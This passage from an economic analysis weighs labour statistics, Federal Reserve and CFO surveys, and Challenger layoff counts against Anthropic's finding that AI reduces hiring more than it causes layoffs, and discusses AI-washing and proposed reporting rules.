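The years 2015 to 2019 were a long expansion, while 2005 to 2019 includes a severe recession, and neither is clearly the right baseline for the 2020s. The starting point also matters. The core white-collar sectors added an average of 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). At that rate, they would have added about 2 million jobs between their peak in April 2023 and late 2026. Adding the 700,000 jobs they lost gives a shortfall of 2.7 million, but this treats every job from the pandemic boom as permanent.

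Levanon argues that a gap with temporary causes should narrow, but this one has widened across banking, insurance, consulting and law. The information sector, which includes much of the technology industry, accounts for less than a tenth of the gap. These industries' output also kept growing while their employment fell. High interest rates would normally hold back output as well, so the growth suggests some labour-saving change, such as AI or moving office work abroad.

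The employment shortfall of 700,000 could result from firms hiring 700,000 fewer people or laying off 700,000 more, so the claim that people were "not being hired" rests on separate evidence that layoffs have stayed low. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* itself names interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring as possible causes.

Its job-posting figures relate more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while the share in the whole economy hardly changed. If entry-level jobs had averaged 20% of an industry's postings, their share would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%. The change is in the direction one would expect from AI, but it is small.

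### Contractors abroad

None of these US figures show whether American companies are dropping contractors abroad, as some of Anthropic's customers had done. If a bank in Ohio replaces an outsourced call centre in Manila with a chatbot, the jobs disappear from a Philippine payroll and US employment stays the same. The nearest American evidence is on customer service representatives in the United States. Since ChatGPT's release, employment of early-career representatives has fallen, while that of older ones has held steady or grown, according to SIEPR. If chatbots caused that fall, contractors who do the same work abroad are probably at risk too, but if employers moved the work overseas to save money, those contractors gained.

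## Employer surveys and announced layoffs

National data show how many people employers hired, but not why they didn't hire more. Several organisations have asked employers why, and most of them, unlike Anthropic, did not limit themselves to one AI developer's customers.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked about layoffs and hiring separately in its August 2026 survey of firms in New York and northern New Jersey, which makes the survey the closest comparison with Anthropic's study. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that 61% of service firms had used AI in the previous six months. Of those, 4% had laid off workers because of AI, 15% had hired fewer people than they would have without it, and 13% had hired more. No manufacturer reported layoffs, and only a handful had hired less.

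The share of New York firms that laid off workers is close to Anthropic's finding that two of its 58 customers had eliminated someone's position. The share that reduced hiring is far below Anthropic's two-thirds, probably because most of the New York firms use AI lightly. At the median service firm that had adopted AI, only 17% of workers used it. Reduced hiring was about four times as common as layoffs among the New York firms, compared with about 20 times among Anthropic's customers. Almost as many New York firms had hired more as had hired less.

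A year earlier, 1% of AI-using service firms had reported layoffs. The New York Fed does not give the number of respondents. If 100 such firms responded each year, the increase would be from one firm to four, which could easily be chance.

In the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas's *Special Questions* (2026), a survey of 313 Texas executives conducted from 12 to 20 May, the 203 whose firms used AI said how it had affected employment "on net". About 10% said it had reduced their need for workers, 1% said it had increased it, and 76% saw no effect. A reduced need for workers could mean either layoffs or fewer hires, but the executives' comments mostly describe slower hiring. One wholesaler wanted to become more productive so that "as we grow, we will not need to add staff as quickly". Another was using AI for one-off projects that might once have gone to outside professionals, much like the Anthropic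 customers that cut contractors. Hoodline's *Texas companies rush into AI say hiring has barely budged* (2026) reports the bank's caution that such answers are subjective and do not prove that AI led to layoffs.

In the Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2025), from the previous December, 41 firms where AI had changed employment answered a question about workers' experience. Of these, 29% had reduced employment of people with little or no work experience and 7% had increased it. For people with more than ten years' experience, 12.5% had reduced it and 15% had increased it. The pattern resembles the payroll data on young workers, but the 29% represents only 12 firms.

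### How large employers expect the effect to be

These figures all count firms, but *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) also reports the size of the effect. It uses 603 responses collected from US finance chiefs in November and December 2025, and another 145 collected from senior financial executives by mid-January. On average, respondents thought AI had hardly changed their headcount in 2025 and would hardly change it in 2026. Large companies expected a reduction of 0.8%, and PYMNTS's *CFOs Say AI Less of a Threat to Highly Skilled Workers* (2026) gives about 0.4% as the expected reduction across all the companies.

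At the large-company rate, a company with 10,000 employees would lose 80 jobs. If 15% of its staff leave each year, about that many people would leave in three weeks anyway. The forecast job losses could therefore happen without layoffs, although Angelo (2026), in *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year*, presented the survey as a forecast of layoffs.

Chief executives were much more optimistic about hiring. In a survey by the consultancy KPMG, 55% of the heads of large US companies expected to hire more in 2026 as a direct result of AI, 36% expected no change and 9% planned to reduce their workforce, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). This contradicts Anthropic's finding on hiring more directly than any other survey here. However, these are forecasts, and the three answers add up to 100%, so there is no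 separate category for companies that would keep their staff but recruit less.

### What a net balance measures

S&P Global, a financial data company, summarises its 2026 survey of private firms around the world with a net balance:

net balance = % of firms with more employees because of AI − % with fewer.

De Lima, Johnston and Malin report a balance of −5 points for the previous 12 months and an expected balance of −2 for the next 12. The expected balance was +3 among small firms, +2 among medium-sized firms and −13 among large firms.

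A balance of −2 means that the share of firms expecting to cut staff is two percentage points larger than the share expecting to add staff, not that employment will fall by 2%. The shares could be 12% and 10%, or 42% and 40%. The balance also counts every firm equally, however many jobs it expects to add or cut. If four small firms out of 100 each expect to add one worker and two large ones each expect to cut 500, the balance is +2 even though employment would fall by 996. Since large firms were the most pessimistic, employment could fall by more than a balance of −2 would suggest.

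The measure also omits much of what Anthropic's customers described. A company whose staff grows more slowly because of AI still has more employees than before, so a manager who compares this year's staff with last year's will not count the avoided hires.

The same subtraction gives a rough comparison of the surveys.

| Source | Who answered | Less hiring or staff | More hiring or staff | Net balance |
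|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's interviews | 58 customers | 67% | 17% | −50 |
| Dallas Fed, May 2026 | Texas firms using AI | 10% | 1% | −9 |
| De Lima and colleagues, past year | Private firms worldwide | | | −5 |
| New York Fed, August 2026 | Service firms using AI | 15% | 13% | −2 |
| KPMG, in Axios | Heads of large US companies, forecasting | 9% | 55% | +46 |

SIEPR reports that only 5% of firms in the US Census Bureau's business survey saw any effect of AI on employment, and that gains and losses were equally common. Together, the surveys support Anthropic's claim that few firms lay people off because of AI, but they give much less support to the idea that most firms using AI hire less.

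### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

Announced layoffs seem to conflict with this finding. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of job cuts announced by US employers. In November 2026, employers attributed 20,992 of 75,321 cuts to AI, or 28%, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). From January to November, they attributed 142,393 of 692,510 cuts to AI, or about 21%. In the same months of 2025, they attributed 54,694 cuts to AI.

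The monthly number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies widely because a few large companies can dominate it. It was 38,579 in May (CME Group, 2026) but only 1,265 in October.

Challenger's researchers work from public statements and government filings, according to CFO Dive. They record the reason an employer gives and do not check whether AI can do the work. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) describes two cases that required judgement. The payments company Visa announced a 7% reduction as part of an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger counted those cuts under AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing posts after adopting new software. The nurses' union said AI was replacing the nurses, which hospital leaders called misleading. Challenger put the 12 cuts under "Technological Update (possibly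 AI)".

That category included 20,219 cuts in 2025, but only the 12 nurses in the first seven months of 2026. Employers seem to have become much more willing to name AI as a reason, so part of the rise in the AI count is probably a change in how they label cuts. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, says companies have gone from hedging to citing AI aggressively because it can please investors, even though it puts off current and future employees.

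The count is also small beside all US layoffs, averaging about 13,000 a month against the roughly 1.75 million implied by the official layoff rate. But AI could have caused more layoffs than the count includes, because announced cuts of every kind come to less than 4% of all layoffs. A dental practice that replaces its receptionist with a chatbot, for example, is unlikely to announce it. Widespread layoffs, whatever their cause, would normally push up new claims for unemployment benefits, but Horsley and Martin (2026) report in *U.S. employers cut more jobs in November than they added* that new claims had fallen to their lowest level in decades by early December.

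### Why an announced cut may not become a layoff

A company may carry out an announced layoff plan slowly, partly or not at all. It may also offer voluntary buyouts or move people to other jobs. When an employer announces a total for several years, Challenger records the whole figure immediately.

Procter & Gamble announced in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). The company named AI among its reasons. If 7% of those workers left each year and none were replaced, the workforce would shrink by 25% in four years (0.93⁴ ≈ 0.75), so the company could reach its target without layoffs. Challenger counts a plan like this as job cuts, but an Anthropic interviewer would probably have recorded the company as hiring less.

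Procter & Gamble's plan alone may account for much of November's increase. The company is based in Ohio, where employers announced 15,790 cuts that month, compared with 8,547 in the first seven months of the year.

### Four explanations for the large cuts

These announcements are still the strongest challenge to Anthropic's finding, because executives at large companies link AI to the loss of existing jobs. Besides Visa and Procter & Gamble, CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) names the technology companies Block, Snap and Atlassian. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, cut about 1,100 jobs, and its chief executive cited AI, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026).

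If AI is already doing the work, a company should be able to name the tasks and the tool, and to maintain its output without the people who left. Montefiore comes closest to this, since the jobs and the software's supplier are known. But only 12 people were affected, the hospital has not made clear which product it uses, and it disputes the union's account. Visa's reference to AI reshaping work is much vaguer. Procter & Gamble's deadline is years away, so it presumably still needs many of the workers whose jobs it plans to cut.

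A company may instead be moving money from salaries to AI. CME Group (2026) reports that Andy Challenger, commenting on the April figures, argued that the money for these jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the jobs. SIEPR also lists freeing up cash for AI investment among the likely motives. This is plausible for technology companies that are building data centres or training their own models, but much less so for companies that only buy AI tools. Ramp's heavy spenders at first paid $33.67 per employee a month for AI. At that rate, a firm with 1,000 staff would spend about $400,000 a year, roughly the cost of four employees at $100,000 each, and would not need mass layoffs to pay for it.

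When a company lays off workers to free up money for AI, AI causes the layoffs without making the workers unnecessary. Their work may go undone or fall to their colleagues. These layoffs should be included in a count of people AI has put out of work, but not in an estimate of how much work AI can do.

Expectations about future AI fit Visa and Procter & Gamble better, since both described changes still to come. But a company that lays people off before knowing that a tool works risks having to hire them back. In the insurance clerk example, an immediate layoff was worthwhile only if the tool had more than a two-in-three chance of working. A company that cuts early must therefore be confident in the tool or have other reasons to cut. Employers have also been wrong about this before. The New York Fed (2025) found that very few service firms had laid off workers because of AI, although a larger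 share had expected to a year earlier. If companies that cut early advertise the same jobs again within a year or two, they probably expected too much of AI.

The last possibility is that companies are using AI as an excuse for layoffs. SIEPR cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who thinks technology companies are "AI-washing" their layoffs, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who says companies are badly overstaffed and calls AI a "silver bullet excuse". Both men have a financial interest in AI, which gives them good reason to prefer that the public blame layoffs on something else.

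Challenger's figures partly support their view. Technology companies made most of the AI-related cuts before November, yet their total cuts in the first 11 months were only about 25,000 higher than in 2025. Cuts attributed to AI across all industries rose by about 88,000. Some technology companies must have relabelled cuts they would have made anyway, unless their other reasons for cutting jobs faded just as AI began to replace their staff. Mixed motives are also common. Tech Jack Solutions reports that the website builder Wix cut about 1,000 jobs, a fifth of its workforce, and cited both AI and exchange rates.

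Over-hiring is a weaker explanation for the cuts at the insurers and consumer-goods makers that drove the November figures. Allstate, for example, cited AI in its reductions five years after the 2021 hiring boom, and attrition alone could have removed most surplus staff by then. Even so, employers' statements about AI are too vague or forward-looking to establish how many of the 142,393 cuts reflect work that AI has already taken over, though the number is probably well below the total.

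Even if every one of those cuts were genuine, Anthropic's interviews could still be accurate, because large layoffs are concentrated in a few companies that a small sample can easily miss. If 1% of firms had made a large AI-related layoff, a random sample of 58 would include none of them 56% of the time (0.99⁵⁸ ≈ 0.56).

### Why nobody counts avoided hires

Challenger also adds up announced hiring plans, which came to 678,188 by the end of November, about 72% of them seasonal. If a company would have hired 500 people without AI but announces plans to hire 300, it adds 300 to the hiring total and nothing to the job-cut total, so the 200 avoided hires appear in neither total. Official statistics also miss avoided hires, because they record the vacancies employers open and the people they hire, not the posts they decide against.

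AI could prevent as many hires as the 142,393 announced cuts without anyone noticing. That would mean about 13,000 fewer hires a month. US employers make about 5.2 million hires a month, so the loss would be one hire in 400, too small to distinguish from normal changes in the job market.

One way to find avoided hires is to ask firms, as the New York Fed does, whether they are hiring fewer workers than they would without AI. This gives the share of firms that say they are, but not the number of hires they avoided. Asking each firm for a number would produce a total, but it would be based on managers' guesses.

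### Rules on reporting AI's effects

Since March 2025, New York State has required employers that file a mass-layoff notice to state whether automation, including AI, contributed to the layoffs. In the first months, none said that it had. The form does not cover hires that employers decided not to make because of AI.

A federal bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI, how many they had hired or retrained, and how many posts they had left unfilled. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it in November 2025, and it went to a Senate committee. The bill will lapse if it has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

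A company could fairly easily report a vacancy it chose not to refill, but the only record of a post it never created is in its hiring plans. It could therefore report fewer avoided hires by planning for fewer people from the start.

Reporting rules could also make employers less candid. Andy Challenger expects companies to word their announcements more carefully as regulation takes shape, which would make AI's effect on jobs harder to track. In the dispute at Montefiore, for example, the hospital would have to meet union leaders under its new union contract if it replaced workers with AI, so it has a reason to avoid saying it has done so, whether or not it has.
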